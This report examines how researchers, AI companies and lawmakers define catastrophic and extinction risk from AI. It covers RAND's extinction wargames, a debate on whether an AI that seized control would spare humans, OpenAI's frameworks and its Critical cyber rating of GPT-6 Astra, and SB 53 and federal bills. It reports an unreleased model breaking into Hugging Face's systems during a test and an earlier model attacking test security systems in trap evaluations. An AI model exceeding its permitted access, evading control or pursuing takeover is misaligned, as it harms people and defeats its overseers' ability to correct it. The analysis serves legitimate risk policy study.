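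RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, the explosions could not reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. This finding applies to existing arsenals, but Edward Geist, another RAND researcher on the panel that The Debrief covered, thought a country could build an arsenal that might plausibly cause extinction if it really wanted to.

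Disease was harder to dismiss as a route to extinction. According to Vermeer, a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and an AI could spread it rapidly around the world. But the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, after the pandemic had also killed the people who maintained its power supply and computers. The report was inconclusive on whether extinction was likely by this route, but stated that "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

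The heating scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. People could survive the warming from extra carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles, but industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the researchers found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

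The team concluded that an AI would need all four of the following to carry out any of these plans: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer still considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The obstacles are also smaller if an attacker combines methods. According to The Sociable, RAND researchers noted that a pathogen might not need to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centres. They added that even a viable group of survivors could die out later, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Under a strict time limit, such as Greenblatt's 300 years, the timing of that extinction would determine whether the AI had caused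 it or only made it likely.

RAND's study is good evidence that a sudden attack with familiar weapons would probably leave survivors. It is weaker evidence about an AI that already controls the world's factories and governments, since such an AI would not need to hide its work and could take centuries. The finding that extinction requires intent is also limited to the three scenarios RAND studied. None of them resembles Soares's example, in which an AI uses up the sun's energy and everyone dies although nothing was trying to kill them. But one of RAND's requirements is a serious obstacle for Soares's argument too, because an AI that kills the people who maintain it before it can replace them will stop working.

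### Would an AI in control spare anyone?

Greenblatt and Soares agree that a completely indifferent AI with all the power would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. They disagree about whether an AI that took over would be completely indifferent. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt defines a takeover as an event in which AI systems that act egregiously against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, other than through deals they largely honour. He thinks such systems might still care about people a little, and that this might be enough for them to spare people.

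An AI that expected to use the resources of many galaxies would need only a tiny fraction of them to keep people alive. Greenblatt estimates that doing so would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people alive might not preserve life as we know it, though. An AI could boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software using perhaps a trillionth of its resources.

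Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar argument in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, and put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend far more than that on gods they doubt exist or on the good treatment of fictional characters. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences could easily be messy enough to include a little concern for the civilisation that made it. An AI might also spare people because someone else, such as an alien civilisation it later met, would reward it for doing so.

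Soares replied that an AI which cared slightly about "something kinda like humans" might replace people with an improved imitation. This is a serious objection to the argument that an AI with a small preference for humans would spare them because doing so would take few resources. Such a preference protects people only if the AI cares about those now alive and wants them to stay roughly as they are.

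People may also die if several AIs are fighting, even if sparing them would take little effort. A delay of a few days to spare people would hardly matter to an AI that controls everything, but it could make an AI lose a war against a rival. Christiano considers this the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to win too quickly for long struggles over resources. If he is right, Christiano's main reason to expect extinction becomes weaker, and humanity's survival depends more on whether the winner cares about people.

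An AI with a slight preference for human survival might never act on it, because the preference is so minor or because the AI is so impatient that even a month's delay matters to it. The preference would also do little to prevent killings during the takeover itself, when a relatively weak AI might find that causing mass death is the easiest way to win.

Greenblatt makes rough guesses from these considerations in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes". Given a takeover, he puts the chance of extinction at 15% from industrial expansion and 4% from an active wish to kill people. He adds a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone if industrial expansion doesn't. He rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is about half of humanity (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%). About half of those expected deaths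 come from cases in which everyone dies.

Greenblatt thinks the AI is about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that a small motive is about 20% likely to be insufficient, which gives a 68% chance that a motive exists and is enough. This estimate depends heavily on the 85% figure. One commenter accepted the basic argument but put the chance of such a motive at no more than 10% to 15%. With Greenblatt's other figure unchanged, the combined chance falls to between 8% and 12%.

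### The same chance of takeover, different chances of extinction

Suppose two people both think there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover. If one puts the chance of extinction given takeover at 25%, as Greenblatt does, and the other puts it at 90%, their probabilities of extinction through takeover are 7.5% and 27%. They could agree about how AI will develop and whether anyone can control it, and disagree only about what the AI would do with humans after taking over. They might also agree on the probability of an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, since a takeover could be one whether or not it left survivors.

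Part of the remaining disagreement is about what it means to be dead. Greenblatt would count people as dead if an AI rewired their brains without their consent to make them approve of it. He would count people who willingly became software as alive. Soares counts replacing humanity with an optimised imitation as killing. He also says he is not arguing "with high confidence" against a small future for humanity, perhaps in an alien zoo or on an asteroid converted into a computer.

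A critic in the same discussion objected that telling people they will almost certainly die, if this is false, is "deceptive rhetoric" that frightens them into worrying about AI. Soares rejected the charge because every future he considers plausible involves something he squarely counts as death. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means it will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he considers that outcome unlikely.

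Greenblatt doubts that people should act differently if the chance that an AI takeover leads to extinction is 10% rather than 90%, because a takeover would be terrible either way. The critic thinks the difference matters a great deal, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies.

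## How bad is a catastrophe in AI companies' safety frameworks?

The disasters covered by the safety frameworks of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, include ones far less severe than human extinction. In a safety framework, an AI company sets out which dangers it will test its models for and what precautions it will take when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI has published three since December 2023, each with a different definition of the harm it wants to prevent. Anthropic and Meta also have frameworks. OpenAI drew on Meta's when it chose its criteria for which dangers to track, and notes that some of its reporting resembles Anthropic's.

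### OpenAI's three definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could lead to the death or "severe harm" of many people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gives no number for "many". The term includes existential risk, so a cyberattack that cost $300 billion and killed nobody would be in the same category as human extinction.

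The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead uses the term "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2023 definition used the same term for harm to one person rather than for the total. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

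OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm doesn't mention existential risk. Extinction would still qualify, but an existential catastrophe that people survive might not. A permanent dictatorship that took power without bloodshed and kept the economy growing might never cause the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage the definition requires, however much of humanity's future it destroyed. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI lists "risks to maintaining human control of the AI system itself" among the dangers of AI that speeds up AI research, but it never says that a loss of control would count as severe harm by itself.

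OpenAI published its third framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to show how it complies with the law, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The framework is about "systemic risk", which OpenAI defines as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm from its most advanced models. This includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident.

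OpenAI's documents therefore use "severe harm" for two different amounts of harm. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the legal framework's figure for deaths is 40 times lower than that of the 2025 Preparedness Framework, and its figure for money is 200 times lower. OpenAI acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", and says this is because that document is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and reflect the company's evolving practice. The legal framework did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the legal framework. An OpenAI employee who says that the company tests its models for risks of severe harm could therefore accurately mean 50 deaths or several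 thousand.

| Framework | Term | Deaths | Money | Injuries | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | "Many" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm to many people counts | Named |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Grave injuries count the same as deaths | Not named |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Systemic risk | More than 50 in one incident | $1 billion in one incident | Not named, but SB 53 counts them | Not named |

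OpenAI gives the figures in the last row as examples of systemic risk, not as a minimum. Its framework also covers attempts to manipulate elections, which might kill nobody. It covers loss of control too, which OpenAI takes to include anything an AI does by itself that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An AI that stole a small sum would fit that description, though the loss would be far below $1 billion. The sentence with the figures leaves out injuries, but they presumably count, because OpenAI says its use of "systemic risk" includes catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

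None of the three definitions requires a global catastrophe in the sense of Bostrom and Cirkovic, who considered a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage too small. An attack that killed 2,000 people, a fifth of that death toll, would be a severe harm by OpenAI's 2025 definition. Economic damage of $200 billion would also qualify, which is well above Bostrom and Cirkovic's lower example but far below their upper one of $10 trillion. Both of their examples equate to $1 million of damage per death, compared with about $20 million in the legal framework and roughly $100 million in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI doesn't present these ratios as the price of a life, but they mean that a purely economic disaster has to be very large to count.

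The 2025 definition also doesn't require the harm to come from one incident. Many small attacks could therefore amount to severe harm even if none reached the legal framework's figure of 50 deaths, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it would add up deaths in this way. One of the risks it lists for biological weapons is an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, which suggests that it might.

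### How a number of deaths turns into a safeguard

A company needs a way to measure how dangerous a model is before it causes harm, so OpenAI uses two kinds of threshold. The harm threshold (thousands of deaths, for instance) helps it choose which abilities to watch. A capability threshold is a level of one of those abilities, and a model that reaches it must have extra safeguards.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks an ability most closely only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. There must be an identifiable way for the ability to cause severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the ability. At least one plausible scenario must reach the harm threshold. The outcome must be "net new", meaning the same people could not have brought it about at the same scale and cost with the tools available around 2021. Finally, people must feel the harm immediately or have no feasible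 way to remedy it.

Three abilities meet OpenAI's criteria: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, conducting cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research, which OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI describes how the harm could come about and sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

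Biological weapons show how the steps fit together. The harm is a terrorist attack with a known pathogen. OpenAI worries that someone with only basic technical training could carry it out with AI's help, so a model reaches the High threshold if it gives such a person meaningful assistance compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's evaluators then test whether a model can help with five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the pathogen. They run automated tests first, and may add laboratory studies or ask outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether to recommend that OpenAI treat the threshold as crossed, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. None of the steps after the first includes an estimate of how many people would die.

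OpenAI doesn't track an ability just because it could cause a large enough harm. Nuclear weapons could kill far more than a few thousand people, and in 2023 they shared a tracked category with chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research. It argued that anyone building a nuclear weapon must overcome serious physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material, and that nobody can study the risk fully without access to classified information. AI self-improvement doesn't directly kill anyone, but it is a tracked category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration could cause severe harms that are difficult to predict.

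In 2023 OpenAI promised to search continually for "unknown unknowns", or kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI dropped this category in 2025 and will now revise its framework only after such a danger becomes known. The criticism seems fair about the tracked categories, because a danger that nobody can describe can't meet the requirement for an identifiable route to harm. But OpenAI can't test for such a danger either, so the practical loss is mainly the commitment to keep looking and perhaps some extra caution about models with unfamiliar abilities.

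### Why persuasion disappeared and came back

Persuasion is the clearest case of a definition changing what a company tracks. In 2023 it was one of four categories OpenAI tracked, alongside cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. A model would have reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI thought such a model would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states".

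OpenAI removed the persuasion category in 2025. It explained that the framework now covered risks that met "a specific definition of severe harms", and that persuasion didn't. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for how people may use its products and by investigating misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole.

According to the LessWrong critique, OpenAI was worried only about "mundane and reversible" persuasion, and the threat will not stay that way. This is a reasonable objection to OpenAI's decision but a weaker one to its definition. A model that could control a nation-state could presumably cause thousands of deaths, so persuasion at the 2023 Critical level would meet the harm threshold. OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails, and the reason may have nothing to do with severity. OpenAI might have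 doubted that any model would become so persuasive, or that evaluators could measure this reliably.

A year later, OpenAI's legal framework covered the subject again, under the name "harmful manipulation". The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring a model after release is often more useful than testing it beforehand. OpenAI now treats an influence operation that undermined an election as a systemic risk in one document but leaves it outside the scope of the other.

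### The same thresholds for different harms

OpenAI's two current frameworks define catastrophe at different scales, but both start precautions at about the same level of ability. The Preparedness Framework's definition mentions thousands of deaths, and the legal framework's mentions 50. For cyberattacks, the legal framework's highest level, Tier 3, has almost exactly the same wording as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 matches High and Tier 3 matches Critical.

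This may be justified, since a known pathogen could kill 60 people or 6,000 depending on who releases it and where, and a terrorist may need much the same help in either case. But the match also suggests that OpenAI based its capability thresholds on levels of ability that evaluators could recognise and experts would find alarming, rather than calculating them from a number of deaths. The size of harm in a framework's definition is therefore a poor guide to when its precautions begin.

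OpenAI defines a High capability as one that significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical one as one that poses a meaningful risk of a new way, with no ready precedent, so "Critical" isn't a measure of deaths either. The Critical threshold for biological weapons does come with a large number, because a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones "could cause millions of deaths". For cyberattacks, OpenAI says only that the ability to attack all software could lead to "catastrophe", which it doesn't define. For self-improvement, the main concern is that new abilities and risks would appear faster than the company could identify them. A model could therefore be rated Critical because it might help someone kill millions, or because it does AI research very quickly.

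### What GPT-6 Astra's rating means

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said only that the company could not rule out this level. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold. The distinction matters because OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it merely can't rule this out.

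A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's evidence comes from security tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included some of the answers, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer after the browser opened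 a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are good evidence that Astra can break into well-defended computers, but almost no evidence of how many people an attack would kill. An attacker who disabled a hospital or a power grid might cause deaths, but the number would depend on which systems failed, how long they stayed down and whether staff could manage without them. OpenAI gives no estimate of deaths or financial losses with the rating. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explained the rating only in terms of Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws, given "the right tools and access".

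The rating also describes what the model can do before OpenAI restricts it. The test scores came from a version with special access for security work, and the public version has more restrictions. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI has other safeguards that might stop some of the requests the models didn't refuse. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards.

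This is why OpenAI could rate Astra Critical on 1 September and release it two days later without contradicting itself. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The 2023 version made the distinction clearer because it gave each model one score before safeguards and another after them. OpenAI could release a model only if the second score was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that score was High or lower. The 2025 version has no second score, so the public sees the alarming label and has to rely on OpenAI's judgement of how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

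The Critical threshold had also changed since 2023. The earlier version required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", and OpenAI wrote that this ability *would* lead to catastrophe. The 2025 version requires a model to do this only in "many" well-protected critical systems, and OpenAI wrote that attacks on all software *could* lead to catastrophe. Attacks on a browser and an operating system would be weak evidence that Astra can attack all software. Astra might still have qualified under the 2023 version, because the alternative condition, about planning and carrying out a new kind of attack, has stayed the same.

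### How much risk OpenAI will accept

A harm threshold defines which outcomes a company should worry about, but not how likely they are. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of helping to cause an attack that kills 2,000 people, and another has a 0.01% chance. The expected number of deaths is 20 a year for the first and 0.2 for the second. Both pose a risk of severe harm by OpenAI's definition, and both could have the same capability rating.

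Whether OpenAI would release either depends on what it means by "sufficiently minimize". The Safety Advisory Group considers the model's capabilities, how well the safeguards work and the remaining risk, but the rules for its decision set no maximum probability of severe harm. The legal framework requires risks to stay within "acceptable levels" with "appropriate safety margins", but its section on accepting risk gives no figure for either. A maximum probability would be hard to justify because there are few past cases to base it on, but without one, even outsiders who know OpenAI's definition of severe harm can't tell what chance of it the company would accept.

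OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI may do so only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The condition about overall risk makes sense if most of the danger already exists because of the other model. But it allows OpenAI to accept a higher absolute risk than it would have accepted alone, because it judges the risk it adds against a world that is already more dangerous.

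A capability threshold also works only if the company knows what its models can do. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. The new rule covers more models but still depends on a capability threshold.

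### The promised revision

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached Critical before such an update, since OpenAI rated it by the conditions in the 2025 version. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a change to the framework, which Constantin calls a rewrite. Constantin also reports that most of the framework dates to December 2023, although OpenAI had already replaced the definition of catastrophe and the list of tracked dangers before the announcement. OpenAI's own wording is milder. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company "will evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to reflect the abilities of future models. It gives no date and doesn't mention the definition of severe harm.

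There was still no sign of a new version by 18 November, when OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described changes the company had already made. OpenAI now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires stronger evidence that they behave as intended. It has held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not changed its 2025 figures of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

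## How do laws define catastrophic AI risk?

OpenAI chose the figures in its Preparedness Framework, but the ones in its legal framework come from California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what AI companies must publish and report. Members of Congress and the AI company Anthropic have since proposed using nearly the same definition to decide when the government may stop a model.

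### SB 53, clause by clause

The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things listed in the law.

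The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material", or set a minimum probability. Lawyers generally call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to affect a sensible decision. The risk of a disaster can meet both tests even if the disaster is unlikely. An early version of New York's RAISE Act was narrower because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A 5% chance that a model helps kill thousands of people would probably be a material risk in California, but few people would call those deaths a probable consequence.

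The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so the definition covers models that a company uses only internally. The model doesn't have to be the main cause of the harm. If a terrorist did most of the work on a weapon, the model's help could still count as a material contribution. But training the model must have taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main definition excludes a smaller model that gave the same help, though the legislature acknowledged that such models might need a separate law in future. The act's whistleblower protections also cover a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models.

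Deaths and serious injuries count together towards the threshold of more than 50 people, so a chemical release that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would be large enough. Some summaries give the figure as "50 or more", a minor error. A more important error, found in the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, is to treat the harm and the three listed causes as alternatives. On that reading, a model that evaded its developer's control would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could do little damage. Under the statute, evasion counts only if it could lead to the specified casualties or property loss.

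Under SB 53, property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property loss. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of equipment and data, and the victim's shares then lost $5 billion in value, the loss under the act would be $300 million. Lost wages and lost sales aren't clearly property either, and the act doesn't specify whether they count. The act also doesn't adjust the $1 billion threshold for inflation. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it isn't required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

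The act doesn't define what makes an incident "single", which may be harder to decide for AI than for an explosion. If 10,000 copies of an AI agent each stole $200,000 on the same day, the total would be $2 billion. A court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 10,000.

The first of the three listed causes is expert-level help creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of the developer or user.

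This list has some surprising gaps. If a criminal closely directed a model through an attack on a hospital's computers, the attack might not count, however many patients died, because a person was supervising it and the clause on weapons doesn't mention cyberattacks. Manslaughter isn't one of the listed crimes, so a fatal leak caused by a model running a chemical plant badly would probably not count either, unless the model had also evaded someone's control.

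The definition has three exclusions. The first covers information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), such as a library book. Information that is otherwise available only from a rival company's chatbot isn't excluded. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military strike planned with a frontier model wouldn't count even if it killed hundreds of people. The third covers harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model didn't contribute materially to the harm. This mostly repeats the main definition.

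### What companies must do

A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. A violation can cost the company up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

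SB 53 does not forbid a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The company sets its own capability thresholds and chooses its own safeguards. The state can penalise the company for ignoring its own framework or misleading the public.

The definition also applies outside technical documents, because a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who says a model poses no catastrophic risk might be thinking of human extinction, but a California court would probably start from the law's threshold of 50 casualties.

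Companies must also report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. These include any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, but companies may also have to report much smaller events. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill with nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, would require companies to report even smaller events.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
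|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or copies or changes them | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Reportable if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it | Same as SB 53 |
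| A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm | Reportable | Reportable |

The difference matters for incidents like the Hugging Face breach. No one is known to have been hurt, so the breach would not meet SB 53's test for loss of control, though it might be reportable if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way SB 53 describes. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control would be enough even if no one was hurt.

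Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, might not cover the incident. The bill, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

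### SB 1047, New York, Illinois and the EU

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its term was "critical harm", which included mass casualties, with no minimum number, and at least $500 million of damage from certain causes. The larger difference was that SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

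Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *California, New York Could Become First States to Enact Laws*. His objections were about which models the bill covered and what it required of them, not how many deaths make a catastrophe.

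The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in June 2025 set the threshold at over 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, as Homeland Security News Wire reported. It required developers to have a safety policy before deploying a frontier model. New York then amended the law along California's lines, so the figure of 100 is a poor guide to the final version. The amended law requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027.

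Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring outside auditors to check each year, from 2028, whether developers are complying with their safeguards. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as closely related frontier safety statutes.

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale, but the Act sets no minimum number of casualties. The definition could include damage to an election, which SB 53 would cover only if it involved a listed cause and enough casualties or property loss.

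The EU presumes that a model belongs in its systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, which can include a single death. The European Commission can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, with no minimum number of deaths required, and can fine it for refusing.

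### The bills in Congress

Since 2022, federal law has defined existential risk as a risk of human extinction, but that definition places no duty on AI companies. Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. The House's FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bills and drafts that would change this.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It keeps California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion but changes the list of causes. It refers to weapons help that "is not publicly available" instead of "expert-level" help, and it adds cyber weapons. A criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital might therefore fall within the federal definition, if the model helped to develop the cyber weapon.

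The bill puts the heaviest duties on companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safeguards reach an "acceptable" level. Safeguards would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. SB 53 has no such test. Suppose a model is likely to bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model would pass easily. The definition includes no method for comparing benefits in dollars with deaths, which would be a serious gap if the disaster were a pandemic.

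The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

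Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. On 19 November Trahan outlined revisions to the bill. The original would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, while her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A week later she had not published the new text.

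Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz worked with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a draft AI bill. It would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also create a "duty of care". The senators debated letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would be stronger than SB 53, which mainly requires a company to follow precautions it chose itself.

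*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Talks on the Senate draft had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz has since said he hopes the two parties will find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

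The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

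### The dispute over Anthropic's AEGIS Act

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, the AEGIS Act, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could issue the order itself.

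Developers would also have to test their models, publish what they find and submit to regular checks by independent evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the draft. Anthony Cimino defended it, replying that the threshold copies California law and leaves the government's other powers intact.

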